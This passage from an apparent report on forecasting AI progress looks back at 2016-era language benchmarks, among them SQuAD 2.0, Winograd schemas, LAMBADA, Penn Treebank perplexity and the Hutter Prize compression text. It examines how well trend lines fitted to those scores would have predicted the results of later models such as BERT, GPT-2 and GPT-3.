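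Another weakness of SQuAD was that every question had an answer in the paragraph, so a program could choose the phrase that seemed most related to the question without checking that it was an answer. For SQuAD 2.0, released in 2018, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang had workers write more than 53,000 questions that the paragraph seems to answer but does not. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question asks for the name of the 1937 treaty, which the paragraph never gives, so the program should decline to answer.

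A system design that scored 85.8 on the original test scored 66.3 on the new one, even after training on the new kind of question. People scored 89.5 on the new test, and a program that answered no questions would have scored 48.9, so the system was closer to that baseline than to human performance.

### Pretrained models on the harder version

Progress on SQuAD 2.0 was very fast, which suggests that the high scores on the original test did not only reflect quirks of its questions. Within months, *BERT* (2018) reported an F1 of 83.1 on SQuAD 2.0, five points above the previous best system, and 93.2 on the original test. On 20 March 2019, a system built on BERT slightly exceeded the human score on Stanford's leaderboard. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) counted ten months from the first results to human performance, compared with 25 months for the original SQuAD.

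The critics were right about the systems they tested, but the weakness they found on unanswerable questions did not last. The rapid recovery in scores doesn't settle whether BERT understood what it read. BERT was trained on SQuAD 2.0's training questions, about 43,000 of which were unanswerable, so it had many examples from which to learn what such questions look like. Jia and Liang's distracting sentences had a similar limitation, since systems trained on such sentences were much harder to fool with them.

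For a forecaster, the cause of the improvement matters more than its speed. The first system to pass 86.8 on the original SQuAD, in November 2017, used ELMo, which represents words using a language model pretrained on general text. In the comparison by Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, adding ELMo raised the same system's score from 81.0 to 85.8. BERT took pretraining much further. SQuAD scores therefore kept rising through a change of method that none of the 2016 scores reflected.

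SQuAD could even have led a forecaster to favor the wrong kind of pretraining. BERT learns by filling in words hidden within a passage, so it can use the text on both sides. *BERT* also tested a version that only predicted the next word from the words before it, as GPT did. This version scored 77.8 on SQuAD's development questions, while an otherwise similar one that filled in hidden words scored 87.9. A left-to-right model has an obvious disadvantage on this test, because it must decide where an answer starts without having seen the rest of the sentence. But anyone who judged by SQuAD in 2018 would have chosen BERT's method over the next-word prediction behind GPT-3.

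### Science exams

School science exams looked much harder than SQuAD, because a program has to know the relevant science or find it, whereas SQuAD supplies a passage containing the answer. The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, had been building a system called Aristo to take such exams. In 2016 the institute also finished running a public contest on multiple-choice science questions for eighth-graders, who are about 13 or 14. The best entry answered about 59% correctly.

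In 2017 Eckersley and Nasser added Aristo's own results to their collection. They cover the institute's set of 5,059 real exam questions.

| Questions | Without diagrams | With diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary school | 61.3% | 36.3% |
| Middle school | 57.9% | 34.3% |

Guessing among four options gives 25%, so scores on the questions with diagrams were not far above chance. The middle-school score without diagrams was slightly below the contest result from the year before, but the two sets of questions differ, so the comparison is evidence of neither decline nor progress. In 2019, the Allen Institute reported that Aristo had correctly answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on New York's eighth-grade exam.

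The two earlier exam scores were nearly equal, so a trend line through them is flat on any scale and would not have predicted this jump. ImageNet's pace fits here too. If the error had fallen by 35% a year from the contest onward, the score in September 2019 would have been about 91%. But both matches with ImageNet's pace were found afterwards, and two such matches are a weak basis for a rule. Switchboard's pace gives 79%, and a forecaster looking at exam results that had not moved in a year had little reason to choose the faster pace.

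Pretraining is a fairly good explanation for the sudden rise in exam scores. Five thousand questions are far too few to teach a neural network science, just as MCTest's 2,640 were too few to teach it to read. Pretraining removed much of that obstacle, and the 2019 version of Aristo relied heavily on BERT and a closely related model. *BERT* had already shown the effect on another small dataset, in which a program has 3,600 labelled examples from which to learn whether two sentences mean the same thing. Accuracy rose from 79.8% to 87.8% as the pretrained model grew from 3 layers to 24, with no additional labelled examples.

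By about 2019, the same method worked on both reading comprehension tests and multiple-choice science exams, which few people had expected. Eckersley and Nasser wrote in 2017 that understanding scientific and technical documents was probably much harder than general reading comprehension and would "certainly be solved with separate efforts". This was a natural prediction, because each test had its own systems at the time.

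### Translation

Translation had a longer series than SQuAD, but a forecaster would have struggled to extend it. Researchers usually score translations with BLEU, which counts how many of a program's words and short phrases appear in a professional translation of the same text and penalizes output that is too short. Scores run from 0 to 100, but 100 is not a realistic target because a sentence has many good translations, and an excellent one can share few phrases with the reference. A forecaster therefore had no sensible error rate to plot, and Eckersley and Nasser list no human score. They point out that Google used human judges to decide whether its system had improved, because an automatic score cannot establish whether a translation is accurate.

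The record scores rose unevenly. On a 2014 set of news articles, the best English–German score in Eckersley and Nasser's collection was 20.7 in February 2014. A neural network only equalled it in July 2016, but two months later Google's neural system scored 26.3. On the English–French version of the same test, the best score rose from 37.0 to 39.9 over the same 31 months, with no comparable jump. A forecaster who looked at the German scores in August 2016 would have seen no progress for more than two years, a month before the record rose by 5.6 points.

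The series of best scores also leaves out the most important development. In September 2014, two neural translation systems scored 34.8 and 36.2 on English–French, below the 37.0 of the older method, which pieced translations together from a table of matching phrases. The two systems were early versions of the approach that took over within about two years, so a forecaster who followed the papers had better information than one who followed the best scores.

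The Transformer first appeared in this series in June 2017, scoring 28.4 on English–German, about two points above the previous best. A straight line through the records of February 2014 and September 2016 gives 27.8 for that month, so the Transformer was only 0.6 points above the trend.

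## Winograd schemas and other tests on which systems scored near chance

Scores on the reading and translation tests rose, but on some other tests in 2016, programs did no better than guessing or got almost nothing right, so forecasters had no trend to extend for those tests.

The best known of these tests consists of Winograd schemas. A schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", "it" is the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" is the suitcase. A program is given one sentence of each pair, picked at random, and has to choose between the two nouns. A rule that ignores the changed word, such as always choosing the nearer noun, gets one sentence of every pair right and the other wrong, so it scores 50% on average. People hardly notice the choice, because they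 know that big things don't fit into small ones.

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the schemas in 2011 as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a judge chats with a hidden machine and tries to tell whether it is a person. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern expanded the argument in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012). They objected that a machine can pass the Turing test only by pretending to be a person, which means inventing details such as its height and parents. Free conversation also leaves room for evasion. In one yearly competition, programs got through five-minute chats by relying on jokes and canned small talk. Two judges can also disagree about the same transcript, whereas a schema has one right answer and can be scored without a judge.

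"The Winograd Schema Challenge" called the schemas "Google-proof", meaning that access to a huge collection of text would probably not help much. It said the most likely route to success was to write down everyday knowledge in a formal language and have a program reason with it, but it allowed for statistical methods if those worked better.

### The 2016 contest

The software company Nuance sponsored the first Winograd Schema Challenge at an AI conference in New York in July 2016. *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz) describes the two planned rounds. The first had 60 pronoun questions, mostly from published books and articles. Only the second would have used true schemas, which are slow to write. A team could win $25,000 by scoring 90% in both rounds, and the Winograd Schema Challenge rules offered smaller prizes for scoring more than 65% in the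 first. *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2016) reports that the organisers had tried out their material on 21 people, who gave the intended answer 91% of the time. The organisers kept the questions on which these people agreed most reliably.

Four teams entered six programs in the first Winograd Schema Challenge, held in 2016. The best program answered 29 of the 60 questions correctly, or 48.3%. One team's programs had misread unexpected punctuation in the question file, and on a corrected file two of them got 35 right, or 58.3%, which is the score people usually quote. According to IEEE Spectrum, guessing would have given 44% rather than 50%, presumably because some questions had more than two possible answers. Nobody qualified for the second round, so the organisers never held it. Charles Ortiz, one of the organisers, told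 IEEE Spectrum that he didn't expect anybody to pass the next contest, due in February 2018, either.

### What sixty questions can show

Suppose a program guesses on all 60 questions. Its score will vary around 44% with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.44 \times 0.56}{60}} \approx 0.064$$

or 6.4 percentage points. The best score is 2.2 standard errors above chance. A single guessing program would do that well about 2% of the time, but the best of six would do so about 10% of the time. (Three of the six came from one team and were probably similar, which lowers the figure somewhat.) The worst program scored 31.7%, so it was almost as far below chance as the best was above it. The results therefore don't rule out that every program was guessing. They are equally compatible with some real ability, because the 95% confidence interval for the best program's true accuracy runs from about 46%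 to 71%.

Fifty questions were enough to rule out guessing, as Levesque and colleagues had thought, because a guesser has practically no chance of reaching 90%. Measuring a trend takes far more questions. If programs had been improving by five points a year and the organisers had repeated the contest after two years with 60 new questions, the expected gain would have been ten points, with a standard error of nine. The organisers would have had about one chance in seven of seeing a decline even though the programs had improved.

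The organisers never repeated the contest, and one score cannot show a trend. A determined forecaster could have found a second score before the cut-off. In November 2016 the winning team reported 66.7% on the same 60 questions, which were public by then, with a system that drew on three databases of everyday knowledge. Fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the error rate in the two scores gives 90% in September 2018. But the two scores differ by only five correct answers, and the same system scored 52.8% on 273 sentences from the published collection of schemas. Guessing on that set gives 50% with a standard error of three points, so the result showed no sign of progress.

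High scores on selected questions were no more reliable. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2015 system that answered 69% of a chosen subset of schemas correctly but did no better than chance when other researchers later ran it on a different subset.

### How language models solved the schemas

Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, turned the question into one that a language model could answer. They replaced the pronoun with each candidate and asked which version made the rest of the sentence more probable. For the trophy sentence, the program compares the probability of "is too big" after "because the trophy" with its probability after "because the suitcase". If the pronoun is word *k* of an *n*-word sentence, the score of a candidate *c* is

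$$P(w_{k+1}, \ldots, w_n \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{k-1}, c)$$

and the higher score wins. They also tried using the probability of the whole sentence, but this penalised "trophy" merely for being a rare word.

Trinh and Le trained their language models on books, news and web pages, but not on pronoun questions. Fourteen models combined scored 63.7% on the 273 Winograd sentences, 4.5 standard errors above chance, and five combined scored 70% on the contest questions. Some of the gain came from a set of web documents that Trinh and Le had chosen for wording that overlapped with the test questions, though not with the answers. Without those documents, ten models combined scored 61.5% on the 273 sentences.

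These were recurrent networks, and their design closely followed one that other Google researchers had published in early 2016. The result did not depend on the Transformer. Trinh and Le trained one on Wikipedia for comparison, and it scored only 54.1%. This matters for a hindcast because the main ingredients of a better system already existed when the contest took place, but a forecaster could not have learned that from the contest scores.

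Progress was fast from then on. The table gives scores on the 273 sentences, as Trinh and Le and Kocijan and colleagues report them.

| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Neural network with three knowledge databases | 52.8% |
| June 2018 | Trinh and Le's language models | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT, fine-tuned on pronoun questions | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, fine-tuned on WinoGrande | 90.1% |
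| 2020 | GPT-3 | 88.3% |

GPT-2 and GPT-3 answered without fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. The two systems with the BERT design were fine-tuned. RoBERTa, a version of BERT with a better pretraining procedure, also had many more examples to learn from.

The examples came from *WinoGrande* (2019), for which researchers paid online workers to write about 44,000 questions in the style of the schemas, with a blank in place of the pronoun. To try to remove questions that gave the answer away, they converted each question into numbers with RoBERTa, trained many simple classifiers on random parts of the data, and dropped questions that more than 75% of the classifiers got right, according to *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020). The fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the roughly 12,000 questions that remained, compared with 94% for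 people. By 2021 another fine-tuned model had reached 91%, and *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 87.5% for GPT-4 with only a few examples in its prompt.

Even after scores had risen above chance, the trend predicted progress poorly. A line through the scores from June 2018 and May 2019 reaches 90% in March 2021 using raw accuracy, or in September 2022 using log error. RoBERTa reached 90% in November 2019, six months after the second score. Ortiz's prediction about the 2018 contest was almost certainly correct, since Trinh and Le were still at 70% on its questions four months after the planned date. But anyone who concluded from it that a solution was far off would have been badly wrong.

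### Word association and common sense

Some schemas were easier than their writers intended. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house in a storm, and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. People repair roofs and remove trees, so a program can answer from word associations alone. Kocijan and colleagues cite a 2018 study that found 37 of the 273 sentences, or 13.6%, were of this kind.

A program that got all 37 right and guessed on the rest would score about 57%. Trinh and Le's best single model without the specially selected documents scored 56.4%, so word association could account for its entire lead over chance. Word association can't account for much of the later progress, because RoBERTa must have got at least 88% of the other sentences right to reach 90.1%.

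WinoGrande has the same weakness despite its filter. Kocijan and colleagues give the example of a doctor who diagnoses Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, after which one of them has "terrible nerves". They also found that 56% of the filtered questions had lost their twin sentence, which had guarded against simple rules. In a 2021 study they cite, researchers attributed the apparent progress to such clues, lenient scoring and knowledge that had leaked in from training data. Scores dropped considerably when the researchers corrected for these.

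That study looked at models fine-tuned on pronoun questions, so it doesn't directly explain GPT-3's 88.3%. Leakage might explain some of it. The collection had been online for about nine years by 2020, although Levesque and colleagues had assumed that the answers would not be on the web. Trinh and Le had already found some of the contest organisers' pronoun questions in their web data. GPT-3's lower score on WinoGrande, 77.7%, could reflect less leakage or harder questions.

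Davis and Morgenstern, who helped create the challenge, concluded with colleagues in 2022 that programs had largely beaten the test and that it had never been an adequate measure of common sense. Part of their evidence was that models that chose the right noun often couldn't pick out the right explanation for the choice. They conceded that several colleagues had warned them. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had written to Davis that the challenge would produce clever brute-force techniques and no understanding.

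This criticism of inferring common sense from a score is convincing. Even a forecaster who had predicted the 90% score for 2019 could not have concluded that machines would have human-like common sense by then. However, the criticism is little evidence about models built after the paper, and it can also mislead readers about methods. The test's inventors had hoped it would encourage research on formal knowledge, but the systems that beat it were pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text and then fine-tuned. Pretraining later produced far more capable systems. GPT-2's score of 70.7% was modest, but the model had not been built to resolve pronouns.

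### LAMBADA

*The LAMBADA dataset* (Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, June 2016) introduced a test on which language models did even worse. The program has to supply the last word of each of 10,022 passages from unpublished novels. In one passage, a character holds out some chains and the narrator begs not to have to wear them. The final sentence says that he "put down the", and the missing word is "chains".

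The LAMBADA dataset tests whether a system can predict a missing word that a reader could guess from the whole passage but not from the final sentence alone. The first filter removed every passage in which any of four simple language models gave the missing word a probability of 0.175% or more. Then two people in turn had to guess the word from the full passage, and other people had to fail, over ten attempts, to guess it from the last sentence. Only about one passage in 25 passed all these checks.

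The best language model that Paperno and colleagues tested on LAMBADA got 0.1% of the missing words right, and several got none. Choosing a random capitalised word from the passage scored 7.3%, because nearly half of the missing words were names. On ordinary passages from the same novels, the strongest model got 21.9% of last words right, so weak models alone did not explain the low scores. Paperno and colleagues acknowledged that their filter was bound to make standard language models fail, but they thought that a model with real understanding should manage the task, since people could. They expected success to require a longer-term memory and some reasoning about its contents, and said that they would be surprised if minor changes to their models brought human-level scores.

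Within four months, *Broad Context Language Modeling as Reading Comprehension* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2016) raised the best score from 7.3% to 49%. The missing word usually appears earlier in the passage, so the paper used existing reading-comprehension networks and made them choose a word from the passage. Much of the apparent difficulty had therefore come from how the models had to answer. (The 49% figure is from a revision of February 2017, shortly after the cut-off, but the method was public in October 2016.)

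The sudden rise in LAMBADA scores was as misleading as the flat scores before it. A forecaster who dated the 49% to October 2016 and extended the line in log error from June would have predicted 86%, Chu and colleagues' estimate of human performance, for the summer of 2017. The method behind the 49% could not have reached that score, because it could only choose words from the passage, and in 18% of the test passages the missing word does not appear earlier. *Attending to Entities for Better Text Understanding* (Cheng and Erk, 2019) gives the record as 59.2% in 2018, which GPT-2 raised to 63.2% in 2019. GPT-2's score is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. As *Universal Transformers* (2018) explains, researchers score LAMBADA both as reading comprehension and as ordinary language modelling, where the program must choose from its whole vocabulary. Scored the second way, the series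 goes from 0.1% to 63.2% in under three years. Cheng and Erk then beat GPT-2 with a far smaller specialised network trained to track which words refer to the same character.

### Near the floor, slow and fast progress look alike

The same thing happened with Winograd schemas after the cut-off. GLUE, a collection of language tests released in 2018, included schema sentences rewritten as questions about whether one statement followed from another. For example, a program read that the councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence", and had to say whether it followed that the demonstrators feared violence. Systems based on BERT did no better than always giving the most common answer. In May 2019 Kocijan and others turned the questions back into a choice between two nouns and scored 74.7%. Another team reached 89% the following month.

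A flat series of scores near chance is little help in predicting how soon systems will improve. Suppose programs know 2% of the answers on a two-choice test and guess the rest, so that they score 51%, and the share they know follows an S-shaped curve. If their score will reach 90% in three years, last year's score should have been about 50.2%. If that will take fifteen years, it should have been about 50.7%. To distinguish these two histories with reasonable confidence, a forecaster would need around 70,000 new questions each year, which is more than the whole of WinoGrande and far more than a 60-question test provides.

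The 2016 scores were little help in predicting whether systems would soon do well on common-sense language tests. A forecaster had to rely on other information, such as how quickly the underlying methods were improving.

### Would a finer measure have shown progress?

Accuracy records only whether a model ranked the right answer first. A language model also gives every answer a probability, and the right answer's probability can rise for a long time before it ranks first. Researchers dispute whether abilities appear suddenly or only seem to because of coarse scoring. For LAMBADA, researchers published a measure based on these probabilities before 2017. Paperno and colleagues saw that accuracy could not separate their models, so they also reported perplexity (lower is better). In December 2016, *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache* (Grave, Joulin and Usunier) reported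 new perplexity figures for LAMBADA.

| Model | Published | Perplexity on LAMBADA | Perplexity on ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | June 2016 | 14,725 | 277 |
| LSTM, a recurrent network with better memory | June 2016 | 5,357 | 149 |
| Word counts, plus a store of recent words | June 2016 | 768 | 270 |
| Larger LSTM | December 2016 | 4,088 | 94 |
| Larger LSTM, plus a store of recent words | December 2016 | 138 | 129 |

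All three June models had an accuracy of 0.1% or less, but their perplexities differed by a factor of 19. From June to December the best perplexity fell from 768 to 138, so the typical probability of the right word rose from 0.13% to 0.72%. Someone tracking perplexity would have seen rapid progress that was not visible in accuracy.

Most of this progress, however, came from a memory that Grave and colleagues added to raise the probability of words the model had recently seen in similar contexts. The missing word appears earlier in more than 80% of LAMBADA passages but in only 14% of ordinary ones, and on ordinary passages the memory worsened the larger LSTM's perplexity from 94 to 129. No model had come close to people's accuracy, so no one could have said what perplexity a model would need to match it.

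A finer measure would have helped much less with Winograd schemas. With only two possible answers, even a slight preference for the right one counts as correct, so accuracy already responds to small improvements, but it is noisy. Trinh and Le's method gives a ratio between the probabilities of the two versions, and a forecaster could average the logarithms of these ratios instead of counting correct answers. If the logarithms follow a bell curve around a small positive average, this reduces noise about as much as having 1.6 times as many questions. The contest's 60 questions would then have been equivalent to about 94, still far too few to measure a trend. A forecaster would have learned more by running one of the large language models of 2016 on the published schemas, but the earliest such result that Kocijan and colleagues list is Trinh and Le's, from 2018.

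The results on ordinary passages, which Paperno and colleagues included only as a check, may have been the most useful to a forecaster. The best perplexity on these passages fell from 149 to 94 in six months, with a larger network and no technique designed for the test. The two papers used different vocabularies, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the later model's vocabulary was larger, which should if anything have made its task harder.

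## Next-word prediction and text compression: the series closest to what happened

The perplexities reported on ordinary passages from novels covered only six months, but two similar series went back several years. One used a small collection of newspaper articles, and the other a large extract from Wikipedia. OpenAI later trained GPT-2 and GPT-3 only to predict what comes next in a text, so these two series come closer to what happened than any test of reading or reasoning.

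### Measuring prediction in bits

If a language model gave the next word a probability of *p*, that word costs −log₂ *p* bits. A word with a probability of one half costs one bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 costs ten. For a text of *N* words,

$$\text{bits per word} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 P(w_i \mid w_1,\ldots,w_{i-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = 2^{\,\text{bits per word}}$$

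Bits per character is the same total divided by the number of characters.

Suppose the text is "the cat sat down", and a model gives the four words probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 in turn. Encoding them takes 2, 3, 2 and 1 bits, or 8 in all. That averages 2 bits per word, a perplexity of 4, which is equivalent to choosing among four equally likely words each time. The text has 16 characters, counting spaces, so the average is 0.5 bits per character.

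The smallest file into which this model could compress the sentence is also 8 bits, compared with 128 bits in ordinary storage at 8 bits per character. A compression program gives likely words short codes and unlikely words long ones, and the best code for a word of probability *p* is −log₂ *p* bits long. The decompressor runs the same model to recover the sentence. After decoding "the", it makes the same predictions the compressor made at that point, so it can identify the code for "cat". Conversely, a code of *L* bits implies a probability of 2⁻ᴸ. *Optimizing and Contrasting Recurrent Neural Network Architectures* (2015) describes a model's bits per character as the theoretical minimum to which the model could compress the text.

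### The Penn Treebank

The newspaper series uses part of the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles. *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2013) describes the usual setup, in which a model learns from 930,000 words and predicts another 82,000, with a marker replacing every word outside a vocabulary of 10,000. The average word in the test text is about 5.6 characters long, so perplexity can be converted into bits per character.

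The perplexities below come from *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which also set the last record before the cut-off.

| Year | Model | Perplexity | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Counts of five-word sequences | 141.2 | 1.28 |
| 2012 | Recurrent network | 124.7 | 1.24 |
| 2012 | Recurrent network, plus a topic model, word counts and a store of recent words | 92.0 | 1.16 |
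| 2014 | Large LSTM | 78.4 | 1.12 |
| 2015 | Large LSTM with a better safeguard against memorising | 73.4 | 1.11 |
| November 2016 | Network designed by a search program | 62.4 | 1.06 |

The search program proposed network designs, trained each one and earned a higher reward the lower its perplexity turned out.

GPT-2 scored 35.8 on this test in February 2019, and GPT-3 scored 20.5 in May 2020. The table below shows when a forecaster at the end of 2016 would have expected those scores. Each line ends at 62.4 in November 2016, and the 2012 and 2014 results are placed in the middle of their years. On the log scale, a straight line means bits per word fall by the same amount every year.

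| Line starts from | Yearly fall, log scale | 35.8, log scale | 20.5, log scale | 35.8, raw perplexity | 20.5, raw perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124.7 in 2012 | 15% | Spring 2020 | Autumn 2023 | Autumn 2018 | Autumn 2019 |
| 92.0 in 2012 | 9% | Early 2023 | Spring 2029 | Autumn 2020 | End of 2022 |
| 78.4 in 2014 | 9% | Summer 2022 | Spring 2028 | Autumn 2020 | End of 2022 |
| What happened | | February 2019 | May 2020 | February 2019 | May 2020 |

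On the log scale, every forecast date is too late, by one to four years for GPT-2's score and by three and a half to nine years for GPT-3's. One participant in the 2021 forum debate found a smaller gap for GPT-3, but a trend line drawn in 2021 could include several more years of results.

The choice of 2012 result affects the forecast more than the choice of starting year. Lines drawn from the two 2012 results reach GPT-3's score more than five years apart, while lines from 92.0 in 2012 and 78.4 in 2014 reach it at nearly the same time. It would have been reasonable to start from 92.0 to follow the best published scores, or from 124.7 to follow neural networks on their own. The most recent data supported the faster line, from 124.7, because the best score fell by 15% between 2015 and November 2016.

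The line in raw perplexity that starts at 124.7 is the most accurate, with errors of five to seven months. But a forecaster would have had good reason to reject it, because it reaches a perplexity of 1, which means perfect prediction, in early 2021.

A trend fitted to this kind of data can still mislead, depending on the period chosen. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined how well 13 OpenAI models predict a fixed sample of the company's code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, so a line fitted to the first four years would not have predicted the sevenfold acceleration.

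### Models trained on the Treebank alone

The Treebank lines did much better at predicting the kind of model they were drawn from. In February 2018, *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (2018) reported a network, trained only on the Treebank, that scored more than 6 points better than the 62.4 of 2016, or below 56.4. The two slower lines give 55 to 56 for that month, and the faster one gives 51.

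Progress then seems to have slowed. *Efficient Novelty-Driven Neural Architecture Search* (2019) lists 55.7 for DARTS, a search method from 2018 and the best of those it compares. By then the slower trend lines had reached about 53 or 54. Both results come from automatic searches for network designs, and other methods may have done better. Even so, they suggest that GPT-2 and GPT-3 beat the forecast mainly because OpenAI stopped doing what the Treebank series measured.

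That series mostly measured how well a network could learn from less than a million words. When there is so little text, a large network starts to memorise it, and Graves found that both of the networks he tried did so easily. Many of the gains between 2014 and 2016 came from ways of preventing this. For example, *Recurrent Highway Networks* (2016) lowered its perplexity from 68.5 to 65.4 by using the same table of numbers for the words the network reads and the words it predicts. Such techniques matter less when a model learns from billions of words.

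Progress was much faster where researchers had more text. WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles released in 2016, has 103 million training words, over a hundred times as many as the Treebank. *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues, 2019) reports that perplexity on WikiText-103 fell from 40.8 in December 2016 to 18.1 in January 2019, with a Transformer. That is a fall of 56% in about two years, while the fastest Treebank trend line implies a fall of 28% over the same period. But WikiText-103 was a few months old at the cut-off, so forecasters had no trend to extend.

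### The Hutter Prize text

In 2006 Marcus Hutter, Jim Bowery and Matt Mahoney set up the Hutter Prize, a competition to compress the first 100 million bytes of the English Wikipedia. As Graves explains, an entry's size includes the program needed to decompress the text. The file contains much besides English prose, including page markup, web addresses and foreign scripts. Researchers adopted it as a test for neural networks, usually training on most of the file and measuring prediction on the last few million bytes.

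Eckersley and Nasser list these results for neural networks, among others:

| Date | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| June 2011 | 1.60 |
| August 2013 | 1.67 |
| February 2015 | 1.58 |
| July 2015 | 1.47 |
| July 2016 | 1.32 |
| October 2016 | 1.313 |

(The July 2016 result comes from *Recurrent Highway Networks*. A later revision of that paper gives 1.27, which may postdate the cut-off, so a hindcast should not use it.)

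The lines below can be checked against two models from early 2019. Transformer-XL, a Transformer that can use text from well before the passage it is processing, scored 0.993 in January, and GPT-2 scored 0.93 in February. The lines all end at 1.313 in October 2016. They are straight in bits because bits are already logarithms of probabilities.

| Line starts from | Yearly fall in bits | Forecast for January 2019 | Date for 0.993 | Date for 0.93 |
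|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2011 | 0.054 | 1.20 | October 2022 | December 2023 |
| August 2013 | 0.110 | 1.07 | September 2019 | April 2020 |
| February 2015 | 0.156 | 0.97 | November 2018 | April 2019 |
| What happened | | 0.993 | January 2019 | February 2019 |

The line from 2013 is eight months late for Transformer-XL and fourteen months late for GPT-2, and the line from 2015 is within two months for both. These are the best forecasts of progress in language models from any of the series available in 2016. The line from 2011 is off by almost five years in the worst case, but a forecaster who strictly kept only record scores would have chosen it, because the 2013 result was no better than the 2011 one. Researchers at the time also trained on versions of the text without markup, so the 2011 result may have come from a different version, in which case a forecaster could have dropped it.

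None of these lines could have continued for long. The one from 2013 reaches zero in 2028, but no model can predict every character of a text with certainty.

The good forecasts also depended on a change of method that did not show in the data. By March 2018 the best ordinary recurrent network that Krause and colleagues list had reached 1.23, while the line from 2013 had fallen to 1.16. In August, when the line was at 1.12, *Character-Level Language Modeling with Deeper Self-Attention* (2018) reported 1.06 with a Transformer. Its model was also about five times as large as earlier ones. Results on text8, a version of the same Wikipedia extract with only lower-case letters and spaces, help separate the two effects. A recurrent network with 45 million adjustable parameters scored 1.27, a Transformer with 41 million scored 1.18, and the large Transformer scored 1.13, so roughly two thirds of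 the gain came without an increase in size.

Researchers normally fix a network before testing it, but recurrent networks could also improve their scores by continuing to learn from the test text, provided they predicted each character before seeing it. Graves used this method in 2013, and his score fell from 1.67 to 1.33. By 2018 a recurrent network that did the same scored 1.08, close to the large Transformer's score. A forecaster who compared Graves's 1.33 with the 1.313 of 2016 would have seen almost no progress in three years, because only the 1.33 came from a network that kept learning during the test.

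Compression programs always adapt in this way, and in 2013 the best of them still compressed text better than the networks. The Hutter Prize winner at the time, a version of the program PAQ8, needed 1.28 bits per character, including its own code. The networks had not matched that by October 2016, so a series of the best results by any method would have been flat from 2013 until the cut-off.

Graves's network could not have won the prize either. Its 21.3 million parameters would take up about 85 megabytes at the usual four bytes each, almost as much as the original text. The winning entry, at 1.28 bits per character, took up about 16 megabytes.

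### Why the scores are not like for like

OpenAI trained GPT-2 and GPT-3 on large collections of web text rather than on the training portions of these tests. It then measured both models' predictions on the Treebank, and GPT-2's on the Wikipedia extract too. A forecaster extending either series was implicitly predicting results for models trained on the same fixed text.

Models trained on different data are also hard to compare by their loss on a fixed text. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared small models by their scores on ten question-answering tests. They combined the published training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of each year. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better models by a factor of 3.7. Their experiments were small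 and covered later years. But if data mattered nearly as much before 2019, the Treebank series held constant one of the main sources of later progress, the training data.

The format of the tests put GPT-2 and GPT-3 at a disadvantage. *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales* (2018) points out that the processed Treebank is in lower case and lacks rare words and nearly all punctuation. Models trained on it learn these features, but models trained on web pages have had little text like it to learn from. The Wikipedia extract has its own conventions, which Transformer-XL could learn from 90 million characters of the same file. GPT-2's lead on ordinary English was therefore probably larger than its scores suggest.

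Models also divide text into different units. GPT-2 predicts fragments of words rather than whole words or single characters. Suppose a passage of 100 words splits into 140 fragments and a model needs 600 bits to encode it. The model's perplexity is 64 per word (6 bits) but 19.5 per fragment (4.3 bits), although the predictions are identical. Only the total number of bits for the same passage is comparable, so researchers have to divide it by a common count, such as the number of words or characters.

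The choice of logarithm can cause the same kind of confusion. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to about 1.73. The first figure is a base-2 logarithm, log₂ 10. The second comes from OpenAI's fitted formula, which uses natural logarithms, and is equivalent to about 2.5 bits. In a common unit, the loss fell by about a quarter. (The two figures come from different validation texts too.)

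### Shannon's estimate of human prediction

Unlike many benchmarks, these series had an old and well-known human baseline, because people can predict text too. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked people to guess a text letter by letter and counted how many guesses each letter took. From these counts he estimated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. He could only give a range because the number of guesses does not determine the exact probability a person gave each letter. Eckersley and Nasser also cite work from 1978 and 1998 that put the figure near 1.3, and much higher for some texts.

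By late 2016, networks had almost reached the top of Shannon's range on the Wikipedia extract, with 1.313 bits per character, but nobody could have held a sensible conversation with one. Graves had printed four pages of text generated by his 2013 network. The text had correctly paired brackets, plausible invented names such as "Lochroom River" and convincing web addresses, but he judged that it made no sense beyond short phrases.

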